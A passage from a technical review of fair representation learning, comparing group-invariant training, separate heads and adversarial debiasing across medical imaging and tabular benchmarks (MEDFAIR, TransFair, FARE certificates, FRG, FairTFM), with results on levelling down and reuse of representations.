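Parikh and colleagues examined whether a representation should be invariant across everyone or only among people with the same label. To widen the difference in base rates between groups, they removed half of one group's positive examples from both the training and test data. The table compares ordinary training with the two kinds of invariance, which they imposed using normalizing flows. Edema here means fluid in the lungs. The equalized odds gaps are in percentage points.

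| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Invariant across everyone | Invariant within each label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult, AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Adult, equalized odds gap | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census, AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dutch census, equalized odds gap | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays (edema), AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chest X-rays (edema), equalized odds gap | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Neither kind of invariance raised the AUC on these matched data, as the impossibility result predicts. But invariance within each label lowered it far less on the census data and gave smaller equalized odds gaps throughout.

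In the X-ray experiments, the flows hid part of the group information, making sex much harder to predict from the representation, but barely affected the disease predictions. Parikh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training encoded more about the group than accurate prediction required. They suspect that earlier invariant methods succeeded because they removed only some of the group information, and that this partial removal acted as a regulariser.

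Invariance within each label also survives a change in base rates. If b_a is group a's base rate, the distribution of its representations is

P(R | a) = b_a·P(R | Y = 1, a) + (1 − b_a)·P(R | Y = 0, a).

Changing b_a alters the mixture but not the two distributions in it. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them after removing 75% of one group's positive examples. With invariance across everyone, the demographic parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points. With invariance within each label, the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 5 to 3 points, but the demographic parity gap grew from 1 to 32.

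This version also has drawbacks. If doctors diagnose one group later, its diagnosed patients will tend to be sicker, and forcing the diagnosed patients in both groups to have the same distribution of representations hides that difference. Positive predictions may also become more reliable for one group than for the other. On Adult, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct grew from 18 percentage points with ordinary training to 40 with this version.

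Parikh and colleagues advise against invariance across everyone unless the groups' base rates are nearly equal. They think it may be useful in domain adaptation when the new domain has no labels, because an engineer then can't compare people with the same label.

### The shortage of unbiased test data

In all of these experiments on shifted data, the researchers created or selected the bias themselves. A test on naturally biased data would need a second, unbiased dataset for the same task. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers rarely know every bias in their data, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead of hiding the group.

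Researchers therefore use synthetic data or add a known bias to real data, but bias in practice is probably more complicated. The real data they treat as unbiased may also be biased. In the separability study, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets probably already contained underdiagnosis.

Biased labels can also do harm after training, when an engineer chooses the score above which a model predicts "yes". Stanley and colleagues set this threshold so that 10% of the negative validation images would count as positive. A network trained with label errors in the Hologic images found 89.8% of the dense tissue in that group when the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% when they contained the same kind of errors as the training labels.

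## What do benchmarks on real data show?

Most of the tests described so far used data whose bias the researchers had created, strengthened or balanced out. Benchmarks on unaltered data show how methods perform without such changes. They put group-invariant methods at a disadvantage, because a model can score better by using differences between groups when the test data match the training data.

### MEDFAIR and the choice of a final model

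*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) is the broadest early test of both families. It compares eleven methods on ten medical imaging datasets, which range in size from fewer than 200 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The methods include ordinary training, separate heads, resampling and three adversarial methods (LAFTR, CFair and Learning Not to Learn). The main comparison covers 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

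For each method and combination they searched 20 settings, and they trained more than 7,000 models in all. An engineer with so many candidates needs a rule for choosing one. Zong and colleagues studied three:

- **Overall performance.** Keep the model with the best score across all validation patients.
- **Distance to the optimum.** Imagine a model that equals the best score any candidate reached in each group, and keep the candidate closest to it.
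- **Minimax Pareto.** Discard every candidate that another one beats in some group and at least equals in the rest. From those left, keep the one with the best worst-group score.

The rules can disagree, as in this invented example with equally large groups.

| Candidate | Accuracy, women (%) | Accuracy, men (%) | Average (%) | Distance to (92, 83) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 92 | 78 | 85.0 | 5.0 |
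| B | 85 | 83 | 84.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 88 | 81.5 | 84.8 | 4.3 |

The first rule keeps A, the second C and the third B.

Zong and colleagues applied all three selection rules to models from ordinary training. The minimax rule gave a higher worst-group AUC than choosing by overall performance in 14 of the 18 combinations, a statistically significant improvement, and did not significantly lower the overall AUC. The gains were at most 0.6 points on chest X-rays. The largest gain, 8 points, was for age groups in a set of about 300 lung scans, where chance has a large effect. The rule requires group labels for the validation patients but does not change the loss.

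### How the two families ranked

Zong and colleagues then used the minimax rule for every method. In each combination they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 11, and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would allow. If they do, a Nemenyi test gives the distance that two averages must be apart to count as different:

critical difference = q·√(k(k + 1) / 6N)

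Here k is the number of methods and N the number of combinations. For eleven methods at the 5% level, q is about 3.22, so two methods must be about 3.6 places apart over 18 combinations. Zong and colleagues also tested the models on X-rays from another hospital or brain scans from a different type of scanner. That comparison has only eight combinations, which raises the required distance to about 5.3 places.

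| Average rank | Worst group, same source | Overall, same source | Worst group, new source | Gap, new source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 5.12 | 4.63 | 3.88 | 5.94 |
| Separate heads | 7.10 | 6.72 | 6.00 | 4.75 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 5.25 | 6.38 | 8.19 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 6.22 | 7.19 | 6.25 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 7.05 | 7.80 | 7.88 | 4.19 |
| SWAD | 2.79 | 2.80 | 1.75 | 6.00 |

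No method significantly beat ordinary training on any measure, on data from either the old source or the new one. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not use group labels, came closest.

With such large critical differences, a real advantage could easily go undetected. LAFTR ranked 2.55 places above separate heads for the worst group at the same source, too small a gap to show which is better. LAFTR may also have performed much like ordinary training because the search allowed adversary weights as low as 0.01.

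The scores behind the ranks vary a great deal from one dataset to another. The table gives the worst group's AUC in percent.

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary | Separate heads | LAFTR | CFair | Learning Not to Learn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CheXpert X-rays, sex | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| MIMIC X-rays, race | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 84.3 |
| CheXpert X-rays, age | 78.4 | 59.1 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 54.6 |
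| Skin lesions (HAM10000), age | 77.5 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.2 |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k), skin type | 90.7 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Heart disease from CT scans, sex | 68.9 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 65.5 |

On the two large X-ray datasets, the choice of method makes little difference for sex or race. For age in CheXpert, separate heads fell 24 points behind LAFTR, although their overall AUCs were within 0.2 points of each other. The gap may come from patients under 20, who make up only 0.8% of the dataset, or about 180 test images. Resampling also scored only 61.2% there, so the problem isn't limited to separate heads.

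### Levelling down

Zong and colleagues warn against judging a method only by the gap between groups, because a method can also close the gap by doing worse on the better-off group, which is called levelling down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* gives the clearest figures, averaged over 13 CelebA attributes. Some of its methods predict all the attributes with one network and others train a separate network for each attribute, so the table has a baseline for each approach. All values are percentages, and the gap is the difference in true positive rate between the sexes.

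| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, one network | 93.7 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Separate heads | 93.0 | 88.9 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 93.2 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary, network per attribute | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
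| Penalty on the gap | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two-thirds by making the model detect fewer true cases in both groups. Reporting only average accuracy and the gap could make this look like a reasonable trade-off. The adversary lowered every score and widened the gap.

Separate heads are a partial exception. Their accuracy was about 0.6 points lower in each group, but they detected more true cases in both, which implies more false positives. Whether that counts as levelling down depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

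Zietlow and colleagues explain levelling down by splitting each group's expected error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), the model's systematic error (B), and the extra error from having learned on one particular sample (V). The gap in error between groups A and B is

|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

In a simple model, the first two parts are large and visible in the training data, so a fairness penalty can shift errors from one group to the other. A large image network has near-zero training error in every group, so the penalty has almost no errors to shift, and the gap on new images is roughly |V_A − V_B|. Only better generalisation in the worse-served group closes that gap without harm. But a classifier that guesses at random also has equal true positive rates, so a method can improve its fairness score by making the network worse.

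The argument applies to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, so it doesn't cover demographic parity. It also doesn't rule out every trade-off. Zietlow and colleagues split CelebA by both sex and label, then generated extra images for whichever group was doing worst. This raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the objective engineers set, which is to maximise accuracy subject to equality. The easiest way to equalise true positive rates may be to miss more cases in the better-served group, as in the blond-hair example.

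### Patient records and other tables

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) looked for the same effect in health records. They used three American databases, the largest covering about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute.

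In one study, researchers trained networks with a penalty for differences between the groups' predictions, rather than with separate heads or an adversary. They measured those differences by either the average or maximum mean discrepancy, and tried ten penalty weights from 0.001 to 10. The penalties usually improved the fairness measure they targeted, but almost always made predictions worse within the groups. In predicting readmission at Stanford's hospitals, the strongest penalty reduced the differences between age groups' predictions by about 98%, but AUC fell sharply for every age group. Occasionally a penalty failed to improve the measure it targeted. For example, one designed to equalise predictions for men and women who were later readmitted made them slightly less equal.

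*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports a different pattern for tabular data. All eight methods it examines tended to lower the privileged group's rates of positive predictions, true positives and false positives, and to raise the unprivileged group's. It describes this as a zero-sum trade-off rather than levelling down. The unprivileged group's true positive rate showed a large, significant increase in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method.

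The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. If a lender approves more applicants from one group, that group's true positive rate rises even when the lender is no better at telling who will repay. AUC depends only on how applicants are ranked, so extra approvals don't affect it. Pfohl and colleagues could therefore find worse rankings within groups where a study of approval rates would find approvals shifting from one group to another. Zietlow and colleagues' account also predicts more redistribution in simple models, because these still make errors on the training data that can be shifted between groups.

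### Are models that encode less about the group fairer at new hospitals?

The strongest evidence in favour of hiding the group comes from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC chest X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six methods. Two of the methods were adversarial. DANN is Ganin and colleagues' gradient reversal, and CDANN is a version that takes the label into account. They did not test separate heads.

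They measured unfairness as the gap in underdiagnosis, meaning how much more often a model misses disease in one group than in another. They also froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the group. Models whose features predicted the group better tended to have larger gaps. In the five cases they give figures for, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. This doesn't prove that encoding the group caused the gaps, since a model that has learned less in general may both encode less about the group and have a smaller gap. To limit this problem, they left out models with an AUC below 0.7.

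On new images from the same hospital, gradient reversal and GroupDRO could close large gaps between groups with little loss of AUC. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and some of the debiased models almost eliminated this difference. But calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, tended to differ more between groups in models with smaller gaps.

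Fairness at one hospital did not reliably predict fairness at others. The models' fairness gaps on MIMIC and on X-rays from elsewhere were negatively correlated in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, and only weakly positively correlated in 3 more. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between the sexes on CheXpert, but on MIMIC its rate of classifying sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

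Yang and colleagues therefore asked how an engineer with data from only one hospital should choose a model for another. They compared selection rules across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, considering only models whose overall AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the group led to smaller gaps between groups at the new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original one. Among the training methods, gradient reversal had the smallest average gap. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are too small to come from a rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results. The test probably used the 1,000 resampled averages from the confidence interval calculation, which would greatly overstate the certainty of the differences.

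*MEDFAIR* found no such advantage. On data from new sources, Learning Not to Learn had the best average rank for the gap (4.19) and LAFTR had the worst (8.19), though both are adversarial methods. Learning Not to Learn's small gaps came with poor predictions, as it ranked near the bottom for both overall and worst-group AUC.

Both studies could be right. Yang and colleagues made many more comparisons and measured missed diagnoses, while Zong and colleagues measured AUC and chose each model by its performance on its worst-served group. Yang and colleagues' main comparison of methods at new hospitals reports only the gap between groups, which can shrink even if diagnoses don't improve for the worse-served patients.

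### Has the verdict changed?

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison on seven image datasets, most of them not medical. They tested 13 methods against ordinary training, tuned each method separately on each dataset, and used more than 10,000 GPU hours.

Their selection rule is meant to avoid levelling down. They first look for a model that is better than the ordinary one for both groups. If there is none, they accept one that is better for the worse-served group but worse for the other. They accept a model that is worse for both only as a last resort. The table shows worst-group scores in percent on six of the datasets, using AUC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others. Random augmentation, in the last column, randomly distorts the training images without regard to group.

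| Task and groups | Ordinary | Separate heads | LAFTR | Random augmentation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, wavy hair, by sex | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| FairFace, ethnicity, by sex | 66.3 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
| Facet, visible face, by sex | 64.3 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000, cancer, by age | 84.7 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, cancer, by skin type | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
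| Waterbirds, type of bird, by background | 84.2 | 64.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

On the test images, separate heads did better than ordinary training for both groups on one of the seven datasets and worse for both on three. LAFTR did better for both groups on three datasets, but on three others it helped the better-served group and hurt the other. Random augmentation was the only method that benefited both groups on every dataset, which fits Zietlow and colleagues' view that the gap between groups is mainly a problem of generalisation.

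FSCL pulls together the representations of people who share a label but belong to different groups, which is a form of invariance within each label. It benefited both groups on four datasets and did better here than LAFTR.

The very poor result for separate heads on Waterbirds is surprising, because they scored 91.6% on similar bird photographs in tests by Sarridis and colleagues. Different rules for combining the heads might explain the discrepancy.

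The 2022 finding that neither family reliably beats well-tuned ordinary training on unaltered data therefore still holds for image classifiers. The statistical evidence is weaker than in *MEDFAIR*, however, because with seven datasets and 13 methods in the ranking, two methods must be about seven places apart to differ significantly.

Tan and colleagues also tested pretrained models that answer questions about images without further training. CLIP recognised wavy hair on CelebA with 67.4% accuracy for the sex on which it did worse, and Llama 4 Scout with 80.5%, both below the ordinary network's 83.8%. Gemma 3 recognised gender on UTKFace, another face dataset, more accurately than the ordinary network (97.3% against 92.8%) and with a smaller gap between racial groups (0.9 points against 2.3). Larger versions weren't consistently fairer. Averaged over datasets, the gap was 3.9 points for the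 smallest LLaVA model and 7.3 for the largest, while Gemma's fell from 10.5 to 3.2 as model size increased.

Debiasing these models also risks levelling down. SFID, a debiasing method for CLIP, narrowed the gap on CelebA from 16.0 to 13.7 points, but accuracy for the worse-served sex fell by about a point. The experiments did not add separate heads or an adversary to these models, which date from 2025 or earlier. Kenfack and colleagues came closer to such a test with their tabular foundation model, where hiding the protected column made predictions fairer but less accurate.

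### Why the rankings conflict

Two of the datasets appear in both benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how many points the worst group's AUC rose or fell relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset and benchmark | Separate heads | LAFTR |
|---|---:|---:|
| HAM10000 by age, Zong and colleagues | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| HAM10000 by age, Tan and colleagues | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Fitzpatrick17k by skin type, Zong and colleagues | −4.1 | −4.2 |
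| Fitzpatrick17k by skin type, Tan and colleagues | +0.1 | +1.3 |

The effects all have opposite signs in the two benchmarks. The baseline, ordinary training, also scored 77.5% for the worst age group on HAM10000 in one benchmark and 84.7% in the other, a larger difference than the effect of either method in either benchmark.

The choice of groups may explain part of it, since *MEDFAIR* lists five age bands for this dataset and the newer benchmark uses two. A small band is more likely to produce an extreme score. With about 1,000 test images, roughly 140 of them showing cancer, chance alone could shift a group's AUC by several points. Alloula and colleagues also found that the results of resampling and GroupDRO depended heavily on the choice of groups in all four of their datasets.

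Tuning also affects the results. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, affected both accuracy and fairness, and that the better optimiser depended on the dataset. A study that uses one optimiser for every method can therefore favour some methods by accident. Pfohl and colleagues trained their penalised networks with the settings that had worked best without a penalty, which may have exaggerated the harm from the penalty. Choosing a model on validation data is also unreliable. For both separate heads and LAFTR, validation and test data showed the same kind of effect on the two groups in only three of the seven datasets.

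Whether a model counts as a success can depend on the measure. On CelebA, penalizing differences between groups raised Tan and colleagues' equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100 but lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2%.

Differences in measures and test data probably explain most of the conflict with Wang and colleagues' experiments, where separate heads clearly beat adversarial training. They tested on data in which the link between group and label had been removed or reduced, and their search for an adversary excluded any that had almost no effect. The reversals between the two benchmarks are harder to attribute to one cause, because the groups, tuning and selection all differed.

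*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting bias-reduction methods, cites research that found three standard datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, unsuitable for comparing such methods. Much of the evidence for adversarial methods on tabular data comes from Adult and COMPAS.

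## Does a fair representation stay fair when it is reused?

Zemel and colleagues wanted one party to clean the data once, so that others could build any number of classifiers on the result. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) give the example of a company whose engineering, sales and marketing teams all want to make predictions from user data, and whose leadership wants none of those predictions to discriminate. One team, the data producer, trains an encoder and shares only the representations. The other teams, the data consumers, train their own heads for tasks that nobody listed in advance. The leadership then has to check one representation instead of every model.

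*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes consumers who want to discriminate from those who care only about accuracy and those who try to be fair. Protecting against the first kind requires every possible head to be fair.

Domain-independent training can't guarantee that a representation stays fair when it is reused. It corrects for bias by adding the scores of heads trained for one task, and the encoder underneath may still reveal the group. To keep the correction on a new task, someone reusing the encoder would have to train a new head for each group, using group labels. The method can't prevent them from training a single ordinary head instead.

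A group-invariant representation limits the demographic parity gap of every head trained on it but, as Parikh and colleagues note, it forces errors when base rates differ between groups. A producer who doesn't know the tasks can't know how large those errors will be. Nor can the producer make the representation invariant within each label instead, because that would require the labels.

### Testing on tasks the encoder never saw

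Many encoders learn what to keep from the labels of one training task, and researchers usually test them on the same task. Pouget and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose. Suppose a head predicts income from a representation. If we replace the representation with the head's yes-or-no answer, accuracy and the parity gap stay the same. The replacement also looks safer, because only four yes-or-no heads are possible on a single bit: one copies it, one reverses it, and two ignore it. A test on one task therefore can't distinguish a rich representation from one that contains only the answer to that task.

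Their benchmark, TransFair, adds four new tasks to each of two datasets. One covers 183,896 working Californians, with sex as the protected attribute. The other covers 218,415 health records, with patients divided at age 60. The table orders the tasks by how often their labels agree with those of the training task. The last two columns describe an unprotected model trained on the original data.

| Task | Agreement with training task (%) | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer (%) | Unprotected accuracy (%) | Unprotected parity gap (points) |
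|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income above $50,000 (training task) | 100.0 | 64.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Earnings | 86.3 | 77.9 | 84.2 | 6.6 |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0 | 54.7 | 80.1 | 5.5 |
| Travel time to work | 59.3 | 59.5 | 72.7 | 6.6 |
| Weeks worked | 54.5 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 5.4 |
| Illness index above zero (training task) | 100.0 | 68.0 | 75.1 | 35.8 |
| Metabolic conditions | 70.3 | 65.1 | 78.4 | 39.4 |
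| Neurological conditions | 63.3 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 24.2 |
| Joint conditions | 61.9 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 17.4 |
| Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 20.1 |

Pouget and colleagues treat two labels as independent when they agree 50% of the time, which is exact only if at least one of the labels is evenly split. The ordering is still a reasonable guide.

The study tested five methods: FARE, which sorts people into a limited number of cells; FNF, the fair normalizing flows described earlier; FCRL and CVIB, which limit estimates of the mutual information between representation and group; and sIPM, which penalises group differences that a restricted family of functions can detect. All five did reasonably well on tasks close to the training task and much worse on distant ones. FARE looked best on the training tasks, but sIPM matched or slightly beat it on some others, such as travel time.

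On the health data, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger parity gaps than the unprotected model had. Collapse could cause this. If a representation stored only the unprotected answer to the training task, any head would have a gap of either 35.8 points or zero. A head that used the stored answer to predict miscellaneous conditions would have a gap of 35.8 points, compared with 20.1 for the unprotected model. A fairness penalty would shrink the 35.8-point gap, but perhaps not to below 20.1.

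When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each new label, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and parity, so the new tasks were not too hard in themselves. The encoder trained on the original label had discarded information that the new tasks needed.

*TransFair* plots its results for the five methods as curves, but an earlier study, *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), gives numbers for the same health records. It reports the best accuracy each method reached on a new task while keeping the parity gap within a limit. A dash means that no representation met the limit.

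| New task | Gap limit (points) | FARE (%) | FCRL (%) | FNF (%) | sIPM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Metabolic | 20 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 75.0 | – |
| Metabolic | 5 | 66.1 | 65.3 | – | – |
| Neurological | 20 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Neurological | 5 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.7 | – |
| Joint | 20 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| Joint | 5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 | – |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 73.0 | – |
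| Miscellaneous | 5 | 63.0 | – | – | – |

Only FARE met the 5-point limit on all four tasks, and it beat always giving the more common answer by just 0.7 to 1.6 points. Even these figures are optimistic, because Jovanović and colleagues picked the best representation for each task after seeing the results, which a producer who doesn't know the tasks can't do.

One remedy is to train the encoder to preserve the original data instead of one label, as Edwards and Storkey did with their decoder. When Pouget and colleagues tried this with FARE, results improved significantly on distant tasks but got worse on close ones. The change helped sIPM and CVIB only a little, not enough to make them useful for miscellaneous conditions.

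### Certificates

Testing a few heads doesn't reveal how unfair the next one could be. A certificate is a number T, calculated from a sample of people, such that

P(every head's parity gap ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is over the random draw of the sample, so with ε = 5%, at most one sample in 20 should give a T that is too low. The total variation distance between the groups' representations would serve as T, but nobody can calculate it for most encoders, and a probe gives only a lower bound on this distance.

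FARE gets around this by allowing only a finite number of representations. Its encoder is a decision tree, and everyone who reaches the same leaf, or cell, receives the same representation. In one tree with six cells, one cell held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. To choose each split, the tree minimises

(1 − γ)·Gini_y + γ·(0.5 − Gini_s),

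where Gini = 2p(1 − p), and p is the share of people in a cell with a positive label (for y) or in one of the groups (for s). Gini is 0 when everyone in the cell is alike and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The tree therefore looks for cells in which people share a label but the groups are mixed, and γ sets the balance.

With finitely many cells, the distance is a simple sum:

d = ½·Σ_i |P(cell i | woman) − P(cell i | man)|

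Suppose three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the women, and 40%, 30% and 30% of the men. Then d = ½·(0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10, so no head can have a gap above 10 percentage points, even one designed to discriminate.

These shares are only estimates, so FARE adds margins for error. It writes the same distance in terms of the mix of groups inside each cell, then divides a total error probability of 5% among three steps:

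1. From the training data, it calculates limits on each group's share of the population, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. From people who played no part in building the tree, it calculates an upper limit on how well anyone could guess the group within each cell. All these limits hold together with a 4% chance of error.
3. From a third set of people, it averages the cells' limits according to how many people fall in each cell, and adds a margin with a 0.5% chance of error.

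The certificate is T = 2S − 1, where S is an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of the best possible adversary. It requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the type of head.

The margins can be large. If one of three cells contains 1,000 people in the second step, split evenly between two equally common groups, the upper limit is still about 54%, and with 100 people it exceeds 60%. Adding cells loosens the certificate because each cell then has fewer people and a smaller share of the error probability. The table shows this for three settings of FARE on census income data.

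| Setting | Maximum cells | Accuracy (%) | Measured gap (points) | Certificate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairest | 3 | 73.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Fairest | 50 | 77.7 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5 | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Most accurate | 3 | 78.6 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Most accurate | 50 | 81.2 | 5.8 | 30.3 |

In the most accurate setting, increasing the number of cells from 3 to 50 lowered the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. FARE's version for preserving the original data used up to 12,800 cells, and Pouget and colleagues report that above 200 cells it generally can't provide a certificate. More data helps, and FARE's certificates were tighter on a national census dataset about nine times larger.

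Jovanović and colleagues also checked one certificate against 24 other classifiers. The original head predicted the illness index with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate put the upper limit on the gap at 39.1 points. Half of the new classifiers were trained for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. All had gaps below the limit, but some trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original head, so a producer who had tested only that head would have underestimated the risk.

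On the new health tasks, the certificates were often too loose to be very useful. The FARE representations that met the 20-point limit had certificates of 48 to 72 points. Those that met the 5-point limit had certificates of 12 points on three tasks and 43 on the fourth, but their heads barely beat always predicting the more common answer.

### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE's certificate depends on its tree. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* introduces FRG, which lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. In the test described earlier, FRG measures a separately trained adversary's parity gap on held-out people and uses a t-test to calculate an upper limit on that gap.

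Suppose the adversary guesses "woman" for 52% of 2,000 women and 50% of 2,000 men. The measured gap is 2 points, but at 90% confidence the upper limit is about 4.6. The encoder would pass if the user allowed a gap of up to 8 points and fail if the user allowed only 4. If it fails, FRG doesn't try another encoder on the same people, because after enough attempts a bad one would pass by luck.

The main experiments used a 90% confidence level and limits of 4 to 16 points on the Adult and health datasets. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Six other methods, including LAFTR and CFair, either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less well. However, each result comes from only 20 runs, and a method with a true failure rate of 20% would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most twice.

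FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit requested. FRG tended to have a higher AUC, especially at strict limits. FRG's richer representations come with a weaker guarantee, because FRG relies on the adversary it trained, whereas FARE can compute the best possible adversary from its cells.

Strict limits still reduce accuracy a great deal. With a limit of 3.5 points and 99% confidence on Adult, the outcome depended on a safety factor that makes FRG's search for an encoder more conservative. With a factor of 1.5 or less, FRG never returned an encoder. At 1.75 and 2, the average gap was 2 points and the AUC was 0.59. At 2.25 and above, the gap was zero and the AUC was 0.50, so the predictions were no better than chance.

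The experiments also support Pouget and colleagues' point about training labels. On the health data, the new task was to predict age, with gender as the protected attribute. FARE, LAFTR and CFair, which had been trained with the illness index as the label, had some of the lowest AUCs. FRG had been trained without labels from any task.

### Reusing the encoder instead of the data

FairTFM, a tabular foundation model from Kenfack and colleagues, allows a different kind of reuse. Besides making predictions, it can use the labelled examples in a new table to produce a representation (embedding) of each person in a single pass, without fitting a new encoder.

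Kenfack and colleagues tested the embeddings by predicting income in Alabama, with gender, race and age in turn as the protected attribute. They compared FairTFM with Zemel and colleagues' method and with Correlation Remover, which subtracts the part of each column that a linear formula can predict from the group. When the head was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, FairTFM balanced accuracy and fairness better than Zemel and colleagues' method. Correlation Remover made the predictions much less fair. It worked best with logistic regression, a linear head that can't use the remaining nonlinear patterns.

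Probes predicted the protected attribute with an average AUC of 0.783 from the original columns, 0.746 from the representations of a similar model without the fairness training, and 0.542 from those of FairTFM with λ = 25. The AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but that was with λ = 0.7, so the strong concealment and the small drop come from different versions of the model.

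The next table shows FairTFM's own predictions on the 120 census tasks and 12 others. TabPFNv2.5 is an ordinary tabular foundation model. FairPFN is an earlier one trained for a causal definition of fairness.

| Model | Census accuracy (%) | Census parity gap (points) | Other tasks, accuracy (%) | Other tasks, parity gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 |
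| XGBoost | 74.4 | 11.6 | 78.0 | 10.0 |
| FairPFN | 69.0 | 4.3 | 73.7 | 4.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9 | 7.7 | 75.2 | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1 | 6.3 | 73.4 | 2.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8 | 5.9 | 70.8 | 1.1 |

FairPFN had the smallest parity gap on the census tasks, but on the other tasks FairTFM with λ = 10 had a gap less than half as large as FairPFN's, at nearly the same accuracy. FairTFM also ranked people better, with an AUC of 0.731 to 0.754 on the census tasks, compared with 0.695 for FairPFN.

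Kenfack and colleagues also retrained XGBoost under explicit fairness constraints for each of the 12 other tasks. The smallest average parity gap it reached was 6.2 points, at 77.7% accuracy. But the gap was about the same whether the constraint allowed a difference of 1 point or 90, so the constraint may not have been working as intended.

FairTFM only partly fits Zemel and colleagues' original plan. The labelled examples influence the embeddings, so whoever runs the model needs the original data, the protected column and the new task's labels. This suits a bank that wants to be fair, but it doesn't restrain a data consumer who wants to discriminate. The embeddings also have no certificate.

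### When the population changes

A certificate applies to the population that supplied the sample. Lechner and colleagues prove that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it allows only heads that give everyone the same answer. If a head gives different answers to different people, some woman and some man must get different answers. In a population of only people like those two, the gap is 100 percentage points.

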